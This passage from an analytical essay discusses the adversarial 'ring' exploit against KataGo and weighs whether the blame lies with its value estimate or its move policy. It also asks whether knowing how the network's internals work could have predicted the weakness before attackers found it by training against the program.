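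This reading is a little too generous if it attributes the whole failure to the value estimate. The policy and value heads share the channels at layer 26, and Wu reported that training on rings changed both outputs. A policy that gave a high probability to capturing the stones in the middle might have saved some rings even with a bad value estimate. To separate the effects of the two outputs, researchers could correct the value estimates alone, then the move probabilities alone, as Nushi and colleagues did with the parts of their captioning system.

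On the other reading, the division did not reveal the weakness before the attack, even though the role of the value estimate was as clear in 2019 as it was afterward. Testing that estimate on ordinary games would hardly have helped, because if dangerous rings appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, misjudging every one of them would barely change its overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues learned that Go programs had trouble with rings only after their attacker had started using them, and they say nobody had known that a player could exploit the weakness consistently. They found the exploit by training a program to beat KataGo, without first understanding how KataGo judged a group's safety.

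The second reading is stronger on whether the failure could have been predicted. If Wu's conjecture is right, someone who knew in 2020 how the network counted liberties could have predicted that rings would confuse it. Someone who knew only that the output meant "chance of winning" had no reason to suspect rings more than any other shape. Even after the fault was public, nobody could list the rings that KataGo would still misjudge, and each new attacker had to find them by playing.
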